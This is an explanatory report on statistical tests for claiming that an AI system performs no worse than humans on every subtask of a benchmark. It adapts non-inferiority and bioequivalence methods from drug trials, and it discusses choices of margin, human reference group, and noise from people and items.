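# Statistical tests for claiming that an AI system is no worse than humans on every subtask

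## What does it mean for an AI to match humans on every subtask?

People who build or study AI systems often claim that a system matches humans. The claim usually rests on a test made up of questions or assignments that both the AI and a group of people have attempted. Most large tests are divided into parts, such as arithmetic or reading. The total score can show that the AI does as well as people overall, but it is a stronger claim that the AI does as well as people on each part.

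Claiming that an AI matches humans on every subtask takes more evidence than claiming that it matches them overall, because each subtask needs its own evidence. Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Makers of generic drugs must show that their copies act like the originals, and trials of cheaper or gentler treatments are often designed to show that patients do no worse on them. The statistical methods used in those trials apply to AI with modest changes.

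A *subtask* is one part of such a test, and the AI must pass every part. An *item* is a single question or task within a subtask. The *human reference* is the human performance that sets the standard, such as the median of a stated group. Choosing that group is a separate problem.

### True accuracy and observed scores

Suppose an AI gets 40 of a subtask's 50 items right, for an observed score of 80%. Its true accuracy, which nobody observes, is the share it would get right over all the items that could have gone into the subtask. Another 50 items of the same kind would have produced a somewhat different score by luck alone, and this variation is called sampling noise.

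The *standard error* measures the typical size of the noise in a test score. For a true accuracy p and n independent items, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.8 and n = 50, that is 0.057, or 5.7 percentage points. An AI with a true accuracy of 80% will score between about 69% and 91% on 95 out of 100 such tests. About 6% of the time, it will score 70% or worse, getting 35 or fewer items right. Quadrupling the number of items only halves the noise. The human score is noisy too. If people also give 50 answers at 80% accuracy, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(0.16/50 + 0.16/50), or 8 percentage points.

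The rest of this report uses one example so that the numbers are comparable. A test has ten subtasks, and human accuracy is 80% on each. The AI matches humans on a subtask if its true accuracy is less than 10 percentage points below theirs. This allowance is called the *margin*, and its size needs a justification, which comes later. The analyst accepts a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a match. Unless stated otherwise, the AI and the humans give equal numbers of answers, all independent of one another. Only the number of items per subtask varies, because the verdict depends on it.

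A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, which the analyst assumes is true until the data make it hard to believe. Here the null hypothesis is that the AI falls short of the humans by the margin or more, so rejecting it supports a match. The *false claim rate* is the probability of declaring a match when there is none, and the example caps it at 5%. *Power* is the probability of declaring a match when there is one. The same test can be run by calculating a *lower bound* on the true difference, AI minus human, set so that it exceeds the true difference in only 5% of tests. The AI passes if the lower bound is above −10 points.

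Now suppose the AI and the humans each get 40 of 50 items right. The observed difference is zero, and the lower bound is 1.645 standard errors below that, at −13.2 points (1.645 is the value that cuts off the outer 5% of a bell curve on one side). The analyst cannot claim a match, because the data are still compatible with a true shortfall of 12 points. The data don't show that the AI is worse either, because 50 items are too few to tell. The test's power is so low that an AI exactly as good as the humans would pass this subtask only about 35% of the time.

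### On average, on most, on every

Even if we knew the true accuracies, it would be easy to confuse the claims that the AI matches humans on average, on most subtasks, and on every subtask. The four invented systems below take the running example's test, with humans at 80% on every subtask and a margin of 10 points.

| System | True accuracy by subtask | Average | Match on average? | On most? | On every? |
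|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on nine, 60% on one | 87% | yes | yes | no |
| B | 100% on five, 65% on five | 82.5% | yes | no | no |
| C | 72% on nine, 40% on one | 68.8% | no | yes | no |
| D | 75% on all ten | 75% | yes | yes | yes |

System A beats the humans by 7 points on average and by 10 points on nine subtasks, but trails them by 20 points on the tenth. B and C show that neither of the two weaker claims implies the other. A match on every subtask implies both, because ten shortfalls that are each below the margin must also average below it. D is slightly worse than the humans on every subtask and 12 points behind A on average, yet the claim about every subtask holds only for D. That claim rules out a shortfall larger than the margin on any subtask, but it doesn't imply a high average.

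Sampling noise makes it harder to show that an AI matches humans on every subtask than to show that it matches them on average. Suppose the AI and the humans each get 40 of 50 items right on all ten subtasks. Pooling the subtasks gives 500 answers a side, which shrinks the standard error of the difference to 2.5 points and raises the lower confidence bound on the difference to −4.2. The data comfortably support a match on average, but not on any single subtask, where the bound is still −13.2. The lowest score in a results table is also a poor guide, because an AI with a true accuracy of 80% on all ten subtasks would, with 50 items in each, score 70% or lower on at least one of them nearly half the time.

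### Who claims "every", and why

The clearest recent example is *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for tracking progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. An evaluator would give the AI and a large sample of adults the same tasks under the same conditions, then calculate the percentage of people the AI outperforms in each faculty.

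Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores above the median of the human sample on all ten faculties. They write that it would probably do well in many real-world settings, whereas a system below the median on even one faculty would probably struggle in some. They reason that real tasks draw on particular faculties, so a system with a serious weakness in any one is likely to be unable to do some tasks that most people can do. This is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis. They also insist on measuring the uncertainty around each score, but they give no rule for deciding when a system has been shown to be above the median.

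Matching the human median on all ten faculties is a stricter standard than it may sound. Half of any group lies below its median on a given faculty, so the average member lies below it on five of the ten. At least half of the human sample, and probably far more, would fall below the median on at least one faculty. An AI that passed would match a composite of the median scores on each faculty, which few actual people do.

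Forecasters also use "every" claims, because a forecast needs a clearly defined outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses 421 forecasters' expectations for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a stricter standard than matching them. A better-known example, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), asks about a single system that can do all four of the following: pass a long adversarial Turing test, assemble a complicated model car, solve interview-level programming problems, and do well on a broad test of academic knowledge.

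The question used to set a minimum score for each subject on the knowledge test. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, still has the older wording, which requires "at least 75% accuracy in every task" and an average of 90%. *Forecasting AGI*, a survey of such questions from early 2025, quotes the same thresholds and identifies the test as MMLU, a standard benchmark. The minimum has since been dropped, and the copy of the question that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* stored in March 2026 requires only the 90% average.

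After the change, a system could qualify with full marks on nine of ten equally weighted subjects and zero on the tenth. The older rule was also flawed, because it compared raw scores with a fixed threshold and made no allowance for luck in subjects with few items.

### The case for letting strengths offset weaknesses

One can reply that overall performance is what counts. If a firm can give an AI the subtasks it does well and keep the rest for its staff, it gains a lot from a system that excels at all but one subtask, and has little reason to care how badly the system does on that one.

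When an AI system is scored by its total, high scores on some subtasks can make up for low scores on others. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define ten cognitive domains, give each a weight of 10% and add up the results. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) reached 27% and GPT-5 (2025) reached 57%. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing made up for its zero for the long-term storage of memories.

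Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total "could be misleading", and give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but cannot store any memories. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest components, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They reserve the name AGI for a score of 100%, which requires full marks in every domain, so the dispute about offsetting concerns only lower scores.

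Engineering practice offers a better argument for offsetting. Developers already make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a working memory big enough to hold an entire codebase. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and consider them inefficient and brittle. A test by subtasks can still give credit for these workarounds. Burnell and colleagues want to score what a system accomplishes, by whatever mechanism, and to include its built-in tools. The AI will then pass the storage items if its large working memory really does the job of long-term storage. If it fails them, a perfect score in mathematics will not help a user who needs something remembered next month.

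Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, answers the weighted total more directly. Fourati's name for the assumption behind it is compensability, and the proposed cure is a family of averages. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the family is

((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

At p = 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the n-th root of the product of the n scores, and as p approaches negative infinity, it approaches the lowest score. The smaller p is, the less a high score in one domain makes up for a low score in another. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58% on the ordinary average but 16% on the geometric mean. Fourati prefers to average the results over all p between −1 and 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24%.

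The 16% figure is somewhat suspect because it depends as much on a chosen constant as on the model. GPT-5 scored zero in one of the ten domains, which would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one thousandth instead would double the result, to about 31%.

The geometric mean also fails to show system A's weak subtask in the table. It comes to 86.4%, barely below the ordinary average of 87% and well above the humans' 80%. The minimum score across subtasks does show it. Fourati considers the minimum too insensitive for practical use because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. That is a fair objection to using the minimum to measure progress, but not to using it to test a yes-or-no claim about every subtask, because such a claim is false if the system does worse than humans on even one.

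### Who draws the boundaries

Whether a system matches humans on every subtask depends on how the task is divided into subtasks. If we merge system A's weak subtask with one of its strong ones, in equal parts, the merged subtask has a true accuracy of 75%. That is within the margin, so A now matches humans on all nine subtasks, even though the system hasn't changed.

Published scores for GPT-5 show that the result can depend on how finely an evaluator divides subtasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give it seven of ten points for on-the-spot reasoning, a domain they build from five narrower abilities. Fourati lists the score for each ability: full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about other people's mental states, half marks for induction, and zero for adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback. An evaluator who treats reasoning as one subtask would record a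 fairly good score and miss the complete failure on adaptation.

The two lists of ten also differ on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as a domain, while Burnell and colleagues think it is worth measuring but leave it off their list of faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and networks. A slow but capable system could therefore score above the median on every faculty in the second framework and still fail the speed domain in the first.

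Money and regulation can depend on such choices. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) argues that whoever sets the working definition of AGI also determines when a company can announce its arrival. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on *many* cognitive tasks against several families of definitions. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise illustrates the point more than it proves it.

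An evaluator can fix the list of subtasks before seeing any of the AI's scores, so that no one can later hide a failure by merging that subtask with others. The evaluator must still judge how finely to divide the task. A finer list reveals more weaknesses, but each extra subtask needs enough test items to support its own verdict.

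## Which test can show that an AI is no worse than humans?

Two common rules for judging whether an AI is no worse than humans on every subtask fail, for different reasons. The first is to check whether the AI's score is at least as high as the human score on each subtask. The second is to run a significance test on each subtask and declare a match if no difference is significant.

### Comparing the scores directly

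An AI with the same true accuracy as humans, 80% on all ten subtasks, is as likely to score below them as above on any one subtask. Without ties, it would pass one subtask half the time and all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or about once in 1,000 tries. If ties count as passes, it would pass all ten about once in 400 tries with 50 items per subtask, where the two scores tie about 10% of the time. Adding more items doesn't help, because two equal systems are still equally likely to come out ahead, and ties become rarer. To have an even chance of passing all ten with 50 items per subtask, the AI would have to be about 10 percentage points better than the humans on every subtask.

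The same rule is too lenient towards an AI with a single weakness. Suppose the AI is far better than humans on nine subtasks and 10 points worse on the tenth. With 50 items, it will outscore them on the tenth about 10% of the time and tie with them about another 5%, but the analyst in the running example accepts only a 5% risk of wrongly claiming that the AI is no worse.

*LABFACTORY* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule of this form. On its platform, an AI agent builds software for scientific tasks such as answering medical questions, and the software passes a task only if it scores above a preset threshold on every subtest. The thresholds are configured reference values rather than scores from a human group, so only the software's score is noisy. Even so, software whose true ability exactly equals the thresholds would pass all three medical subtests only one time in eight.

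Large test sets reduce this problem. Wu and colleagues use between 285 and 4,183 cases per subtest. One of their narrowest results is a score of 89.8% against a bar of 88% on 3,000 DNA sequences. That lead is about three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance, but the rule would have accepted the same lead on 30 sequences. They also report only the ten systems that cleared every bar, and warn that a success rate cannot be inferred from these.

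### Treating "no significant difference" as a match

A significance test allows for noise. The usual null hypothesis is that the AI and the humans are equally accurate, and a two-sided 5% test rejects it when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Failing to reject it is not evidence of equality, because a test with a small sample rarely rejects the null hypothesis even when the accuracies differ.

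The table gives the chance that such tests find no significant shortfall on any of the ten subtasks, for two AIs. Under the running example's margin, one is a failure, at 10 points worse than the humans on every subtask, and the other is a match, at 3 points worse on every subtask.

| Items per subtask | AI 10 points worse | AI 3 points worse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 65% |
| 50 | 9% | 57% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 31% |
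| 2,000 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

With 20 items per subtask, the AI that should fail passes almost a third of the time. The AI that should pass almost never does with 2,000 items, because the test is precise enough to detect a difference too small to matter. A developer who wanted a favourable verdict would therefore use as few items as readers would accept.

Makers of generic drugs once worked under a modified version of this rule, which *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) calls the "power approach". A non-significant difference counted as evidence of equivalence only if the study had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference big enough to matter. This requirement excludes tiny studies but still penalises precise ones. In one of the paper's examples, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable and the study observes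 a difference of 10. The power approach declares the drugs equivalent if the standard error is 6, but not if it is 2, even though the estimate is then three times as precise.

The power approach does no better in the running example. Suppose the AI scores 74% and the humans 80% on one subtask, with 300 answers each. The shortfall is not significant, and the estimated power to detect a 10-point difference is 83%, so the approach declares a match. It shouldn't, because the lower bound on the difference is −11.6 points, and a shortfall beyond the 10-point margin is still plausible. With the same scores but 1,000 answers each, the shortfall is significant and the approach declares no match, even though the lower bound is now −9.1 points, which rules out a shortfall beyond the margin.

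The power approach doesn't hold the false claim rate at 5% either. Schuirmann calculated that the rate could reach 6% in a small study and nearly 10% in a larger one, and that it would approach 20% as studies grew.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The remedy is the running example's null hypothesis, which presumes that the AI is inferior and leaves it to the data to show otherwise. Write a for the AI's true accuracy on a subtask, h for the human reference and M for the margin. The two hypotheses are

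null: h − a ≥ M (the AI falls short by the margin or more)

alternative: h − a < M (any shortfall is smaller than the margin).

The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), sets out the same pair of hypotheses for comparing a new drug with an established one. A test of this null hypothesis is called a *non-inferiority test*.

Let â and ĥ be the observed scores, from n AI answers and m human answers. The test statistic is

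z = (â − ĥ + M) / SE, where SE = √(â(1 − â)/n + ĥ(1 − ĥ)/m).

The statistic z measures how many standard errors the observed difference lies above −M. If the AI's true shortfall is exactly M, z approximately follows a standard bell curve and exceeds 1.645 in about 5% of tests. If the true shortfall is larger, z exceeds 1.645 less often. An analyst who declares a match only when z is above 1.645 therefore makes a false claim on a subtask at most about 5% of the time, whether the subtask has 100 items or 10,000. Subtasks with very few items need exact methods instead of this approximation.

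Multiplying both sides of z > 1.645 by the standard error and rearranging gives

â − ĥ − 1.645 × SE > −M.

The left side is the lower bound, so z exceeds 1.645 exactly when the lower bound lies above −M. The bound is more useful to publish than z, because a reader who thinks the margin was too generous can compare the bound with a stricter margin.

With the hypotheses this way round, a small test no longer favours the developer. Noise pushes the lower bound further below the observed difference, so the developer needs more data or a better system to pass. If M is zero, the formula gives the ordinary one-sided test of whether the AI is better than the humans.

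### One subtask, worked through

Suppose the AI gets 41 of 50 items right on one subtask and the humans get 40 of 50, so the scores are 82% and 80%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18/50 + 0.80 × 0.20/50), or 7.8 points. The observed difference of +2 is 12 points above the margin of −10, so z is 12/7.8, or 1.53. The lower bound is 2 − 1.645 × 7.8, or −10.9 points. Because this is below −10, the test fails to show that the AI is no worse than the humans, even though the AI scored higher.

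If the AI instead gets 82 of 100 right and the humans get 80 of 100, the standard error falls to 5.5 points, z rises to 2.16 and the lower bound rises to −7.1. The claim now passes, even though the two percentages haven't changed.

With 50 answers, the analyst would have declared a match under either of the earlier rules, because the AI has the higher score and the difference is far from statistically significant. But the AI leads by one item. An AI whose true accuracy was 10 points below the humans' would do at least this well by luck about 10% of the time, which is above the analyst's limit of 5%.

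### Why generic drugs need two tests

Generic drugs are tested for differences from the original in both directions, but most AI claims only need a test in one direction, that the AI is no worse than humans. In a typical bioequivalence trial, healthy volunteers take the copy on one occasion and the original on another, in random order. Researchers take regular blood samples and compare the total amount of drug absorbed and its peak concentration. Too little of the drug in the blood may not work and too much may be toxic, so the copy's levels can be neither much lower nor much higher than the original's.

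Schuirmann's solution was to run two one-sided tests, a procedure now known as TOST. If d is the observed difference between the copy and the original, and the true difference must lie between a lower limit θ₁ and an upper limit θ₂, the statistics are

t₁ = (d − θ₁)/SE and t₂ = (θ₂ − d)/SE.

The analyst declares equivalence only if both test statistics exceed the 5% cut-off, which for small trials comes from the t distribution and is a little above 1.645. This gives the same answer as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval around d lies between the limits, because a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

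Using two tests at 5% each keeps the risk of a false claim to at most 5%, not 10%, because the true difference cannot be both too low and too high. If the copy delivers too little, a false claim requires the test against the lower limit to go wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time. Senn, in *Blood Simple?*, imagines two regulators, one who worries only about toxic doses and one who worries only about ineffective ones. Each must be satisfied separately, and neither can give part of a 5% allowance to the other.

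Regulators apply this procedure to ratios. Under the FDA's current bioequivalence guidance, the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's geometric mean to the original's must lie within 80.00% to 125.00%. The analyst works with logarithms, and on a logarithmic scale the two limits are equally far from 100% because 1/0.8 is 1.25.

This rule requires the whole interval to fit inside the limits, so the average of a generic drug that passes usually lies well inside them. A generic that truly delivered 20% less than the original would pass at most 5% of the time.

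One objection to TOST is that it is needlessly strict in small studies. When the interval is wider than the gap between the limits, no result can pass, so the false claim rate is zero even though the analyst would have tolerated 5%. Statisticians have proposed ways to bring the rate closer to 5%, but these seem worse than the problem they address. Schuirmann examined one proposal that in effect subtracts one test's p-value from the other's. (A p-value is the chance of data at least this favourable if the null hypothesis is true, and a small one counts as evidence against it.) A study with p-values of 0.44 and 0.40, which are far too large to pass TOST, would then end up with 0.04 and pass. Senn notes that, with a small enough trial, all such proposals allow a claim of equivalence even when the estimate itself is outside the limits.

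A capability claim usually needs only the lower limit. The FDA makes the same point about non-inferiority trials, since a new drug that is better than the old one is not equivalent to it, but it isn't inferior either. An AI that scores 95% where humans score 80% would fail an equivalence test with limits of 10 points either way, even though it is no worse than they are. The upper limit matters when the AI has to imitate people. If a test publisher uses an AI in place of human candidates to find out how hard a new exam is, an AI that scores too high is as misleading as one that scores too low.

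Dropping the upper limit also helps a little on small subtasks. If the AI and the humans each give 20 answers and the humans get 16 right, no AI score could pass the equivalence test, but a score of 18 would pass the non-inferiority test. The bell-curve approximation is rough with so few answers, though.

### Five per cent or two and a half?

The running example uses a one-sided error rate of 5%, the convention in bioequivalence. Non-inferiority trials normally use 2.5%. FDA judges them by one end of a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% on that side. EMA, the European regulator, does the same in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The draft also applies the 95% interval to trials that test whether two treatments are equally effective in patients, but it does not cover bioequivalence.

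The difference is mostly historical. Trials that compare a new drug with a placebo use a two-sided 5% test, but no regulator would approve a drug for being significantly worse than a placebo, so the risk of a wrongful approval is 2.5%. Non-inferiority trials kept that figure. Senn sees no good reason for bioequivalence trials to be less strict and would rather run each of Schuirmann's two tests at 2.5%.

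Published trials also vary in the false-positive rate they allow. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) reviewed 163 non-inferiority trials from five leading medical journals. About two thirds used a one-sided rate of 2.5% or less, nearly a third used 5%, and four used 10%.

Moving from 5% to 2.5% replaces 1.645 with 1.96 in the formulas. For the subtask with scores of 82% and 80%, the lower bound is above −10 points with about 58 answers each from the AI and the humans at the 5% rate, or about 83 each at the 2.5% rate. With 100 answers each, the claim passes at either rate. The stricter rate seems better for a claim that will influence regulation or large contracts, because it is required in medicine for the closest equivalent. Analysts should choose the rate before they see the scores.

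### Four possible verdicts

A test that can only pass or fail hides the difference between an AI that did badly and a test that was too small. Adding an *upper bound*, 1.645 standard errors above the observed difference, separates the two. Together the bounds form a 90% interval, which leads to one of four verdicts:

- **Shown no worse:** the lower bound is above −M.
- **Shown better:** the lower bound is above zero, which also shows that the AI is no worse.
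- **Shown worse than the margin:** the upper bound is below −M.
- **Inconclusive:** −M lies between the two bounds.

The table applies them to a single subtask with a human score of 80% and a margin of 10 points.

| AI score | Answers each | Difference | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 200 | +12 | +6.4 to +17.6 | better |
| 82% | 200 | +2 | −4.5 to +8.5 | no worse |
| 82% | 50 | +2 | −10.9 to +14.9 | inconclusive |
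| 76% | 1,000 | −4 | −7.0 to −1.0 | no worse |
| 72% | 200 | −8 | −15.0 to −1.0 | inconclusive |
| 62% | 200 | −18 | −25.3 to −10.7 | worse than the margin |

In the rows for 76% and 72%, the whole interval lies below zero, so the data show that the AI is less accurate than the humans. At 76%, they also show that the shortfall is smaller than the margin, so the verdict is still "no worse" as the test defines it. At 72%, they don't show whether the shortfall is smaller or larger than the margin.

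Such cases occur in medicine. Aberegg and colleagues sorted 182 comparisons using the scheme in CONSORT, a widely used reporting standard for trials, which yields the same four verdicts. The new treatment was better in 15% of comparisons, no worse in 64% and worse by more than the margin in 2%, while the other 19% were inconclusive. In 18 comparisons, about one in ten, the new treatment was significantly worse than the old one, but the verdict was "no worse" (three cases) or "inconclusive" (fifteen). In a trial of antibiotics for appendicitis, treatment failed 27 percentage points more often with antibiotics than with surgery. The verdict was "inconclusive" because the interval, from 22 to 33 points, included the margin of 24.

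Aberegg and colleagues object that this scheme favours new treatments. A new treatment counts as better when its whole interval lies above zero, but it counts as inferior only when its whole interval lies below the margin. This asymmetry is defensible if the margin is the smallest shortfall that matters, since any smaller shortfall is then harmless. Their complaint about how results are worded is harder to dismiss. "Inconclusive" is a strange summary of the appendicitis trial, and "matches humans" would be misleading for the AI that scored 76%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by publishing both bounds of the interval and saying, where it is true, that the AI is measurably worse than the humans but by less than the margin.

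Analysts can move from "no worse" to "better" on a single subtask without any statistical penalty, because a lower bound above zero is also above −10. FDA allows this for a trial with one main outcome and one dose. Moving the other way is much riskier. A company might try to show that its AI is better than humans, get a lower bound of −6 points, and then claim that the AI is no worse, using a margin of 7. A margin chosen to fit the data will always produce a pass. FDA does not accept a finding of non-inferiority when the margin was chosen after the results were known, and EMA says such switches are often attempts to rescue a failed trial.

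## Whose performance is the human standard, and how is its noise counted?

The running example puts human accuracy at 80% without specifying which humans. An AI that matches the average adult on legal questions may still be far behind the average lawyer. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the US), because they want to compare AI systems with people in general. A hospital considering replacing a radiologist should compare the AI with radiologists. Evaluators must then decide which summary of the chosen group's performance the AI has to match, and account for being able to test only some of its members.

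### Mean, median, best or team

Suppose people's true accuracies on a subtask follow a bell curve with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two thirds of people are between 72% and 88%. The table shows the accuracy the AI would have to match under different choices of human reference.

| Human reference | What a match shows | Accuracy to match |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The AI gets about as many items right as the group does on average | 80% |
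| Median | The AI is about as good as the middle person | 80% |
| 90th percentile | The AI is about as good as someone who beats nine in ten | 90% |
| Best of 5 people tested | The AI is about as good as the best of those five | about 89% |
| Best of 20 people tested | The AI is about as good as the best of those twenty | about 95% |
| Majority vote of three | The AI is about as good as a small team | about 90% |

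The mean suits claims about total output, such as how many scans a department would read correctly if the AI read them all. In breast imaging, *Impact of artificial intelligence support on accuracy and reading time* includes a planned test of whether an AI working alone is non-inferior to the radiologists' average. The median suits claims about a typical person, and a few odd results hardly affect it. If nine people score 85% and a tenth, who is not paying attention, scores 35%, the mean is 80% but the median is still 85%. The median is somewhat noisier, though, with a standard error of 4.3 points against 3.6 for the mean in a sample of five people from the bell curve above.

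Some claims compare the AI with a randomly drawn expert. If the claim is about how many items such an expert would get right on average, the reference is the mean. But a client may want to know how likely the AI is to be as good as the person they would otherwise have hired, and that depends on how much people differ. For example, an AI with a true accuracy of 71% is within the 10-point margin of the mean, but 87% of people are more accurate. The next section discusses whether human variation should affect the size of the margin.

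The best person tested is a poor reference. The best of 20 people will usually be better than the best of five, so the standard depends on how many people the evaluator recruits. Luck also inflates the top score. If 20 people all have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and each answers 50 items, the highest score will average about 90%. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring an AI to reach the sample maximum on every faculty, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. They chose the 99th percentile instead for their most demanding profile.

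A percentile doesn't rise with sample size, but estimating a high one takes many people. With 100 people whose true accuracies are known, the standard error is 0.8 points for the mean, 1.4 for the 90th percentile and roughly 3 for the 99th. The estimate of the 99th percentile depends on the one or two best people in the sample.

A team is the right reference when the AI would replace a team or join one. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* compares screening by human readers with screening in which an AI is the second reader, including arbitration and using a margin of 5 percentage points. Teams can be much better than their members. If three people each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right and make their mistakes independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. Real colleagues tend to make some of the same mistakes, so they gain less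 from voting.

### Treating the human score as exact

It is tempting to take a published human score as a fixed line that the AI must reach. In the previous section's example, with scores of 82% and 80% on 50 answers each, the AI narrowly failed with a lower bound of −10.9 points. If the analyst treats the 80% as exact, only the AI's noise remains in the standard error:

√(0.82 × 0.18/50) = 5.4 points.

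The lower bound becomes 2 − 1.645 × 5.4, or −6.9 points, and the AI passes on the same data.

This shortcut raises the false claim rate. An AI that is truly 10 points worse than the humans would pass about 11% of the time, rather than 5%. The problem gets worse if the evaluator collects more answers from the AI, which is cheap, but no more from people. With 5,000 AI answers and 50 human ones, the false claim rate is about 43%, because the evaluator knows the AI's accuracy almost exactly and the verdict depends on whether the 50 human answers happened to score low.

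Treating the human standard as exact is correct only when it is a fixed number, such as the pass mark of a licensing exam. The claim is then that the AI would pass the exam, not that it matches the people who take it.

### Noise from people

A standard error that includes the noise in the human score can still be too small, because the formula used so far assumes that all human answers are independent. They aren't if a few people give many answers each. The human score then depends on both how hard the sampled items are and how good the sampled people are. Adding items reduces only the noise from the choice of items.

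Suppose five people take the test, and the standard deviation of their true accuracies is 8 points. However many items they answer, their mean has a standard error of at least 8/√5, or 3.6 points. The analyst must estimate the standard deviation from just five people, so the cut-off comes from the t distribution with four degrees of freedom and is 2.132 instead of 1.645. Multiplying the standard error by this cut-off puts the lower bound 7.6 points below the observed difference. With a 10-point margin, the AI can therefore pass only if it scores no more than 2.4 points below the five people's mean, even before counting any noise from items. An AI exactly as good as the wider group would pass about 74% of the time, even with unlimited items.

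| People tested | Margin used up by noise from people |
|---|---|
| 3 | 13.5 points |
| 5 | 7.6 points |
| 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 1.9 points |

If three people were tested, the AI would have to outscore them by more than 3.5 points to show that it is no worse than the group they came from.

According to *Docs are ROCs* (2020), a paper on estimating average human performance in diagnostic studies, confidence intervals for doctors' pooled accuracy almost always account for the number of cases but not the number of doctors. This omission matters most in studies with fewer than ten doctors, which are common.

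An analyst can leave out the noise from sampling people if the claim is only about the people tested. For example, a firm that compares an AI with its own five reviewers may not care how other reviewers would have done. But a claim that the AI "matches humans" or "matches radiologists" is about a wider group, so the analyst must treat the people tested as a sample from that group.

### People and items as two random samples

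Radiology has a standard way of handling both kinds of noise. In a *multi-reader, multi-case* study, several radiologists (the readers) examine the same set of scans (the cases), and the analyst treats both as random samples. *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis* gives the typical size as 4 to 10 readers, with 25 to 100 diseased cases and as many healthy ones. These studies usually compare two kinds of scan. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* sets out one of the two most common models:

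θ̂ᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

Here θ̂ᵢⱼ is the score of reader j with scan type i, μ is a constant, and τᵢ is the effect of the scan type. Rⱼ reflects how good reader j is in general, and (τR)ᵢⱼ reflects how much better or worse that reader does with scan type i in particular. εᵢⱼ is the remaining error, which is correlated across readers because a difficult set of cases lowers everyone's score.

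The score in these studies is usually the AUC, the chance that a reader finds a random diseased case more suspicious than a random healthy one. The methods also work for answers that are either right or wrong, according to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*.

The same reasoning gives a simple formula for an AI test. If J people each answer the same n items, the variance of their mean score is approximately

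P/J + I/n + E/(J × n),

where P is the variance in accuracy between people, I is the variance in easiness between items, and E is what remains, such as one person happening to know one answer. In the running example, the variance of a single answer is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. Suppose the standard deviation is 8 points between people and 20 points between items. Then P is 0.0064, I is 0.04 and E is 0.1136.

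| Design | Answers | Standard error if all answers were independent | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people, same 50 items | 250 | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 people, same 500 items | 2,500 | 0.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 25 people, 10 different items each | 250 | 2.5 points | just under 3 points |

The second design collects ten times as many answers as the third but is less precise. An evaluator who can pay for 250 human answers should spread them over many people, unless recruiting or training each person is expensive. If the AI answers the same items as the people, some of the noise from items cancels out, as a later section explains, but the noise from people does not.

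Treating findings from the same case or reader as independent can make weak evidence look very strong. In one study of animal X-rays, 11 veterinary radiologists and an AI interpreted many of the same 50 cases, producing more than 16,000 findings. The researchers compared the readers with a test that assumes every finding is independent. The commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the findings were clustered by case and by reader, so the reported significance was probably overstated.

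The FDA's iMRMC program does these calculations and is freely available. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, used it to pool nine studies with 101 radiologists and 2,652 mammograms. They tested whether an AI could remove the least suspicious mammograms without lowering the radiologists' AUC by 0.05 or more. The lower confidence limit for the change in AUC stayed above −0.05 at eight of the nine cut-offs. At the most extreme cut-off, which left radiologists only the most suspicious category to read, it was −0.052.

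Their comparison used the same radiologists on both sides, so Rⱼ cancelled out when the analysts subtracted one score from the other. Rⱼ doesn't cancel when an AI working alone is compared with humans, so the result depends partly on whether the study happened to recruit strong or weak readers.

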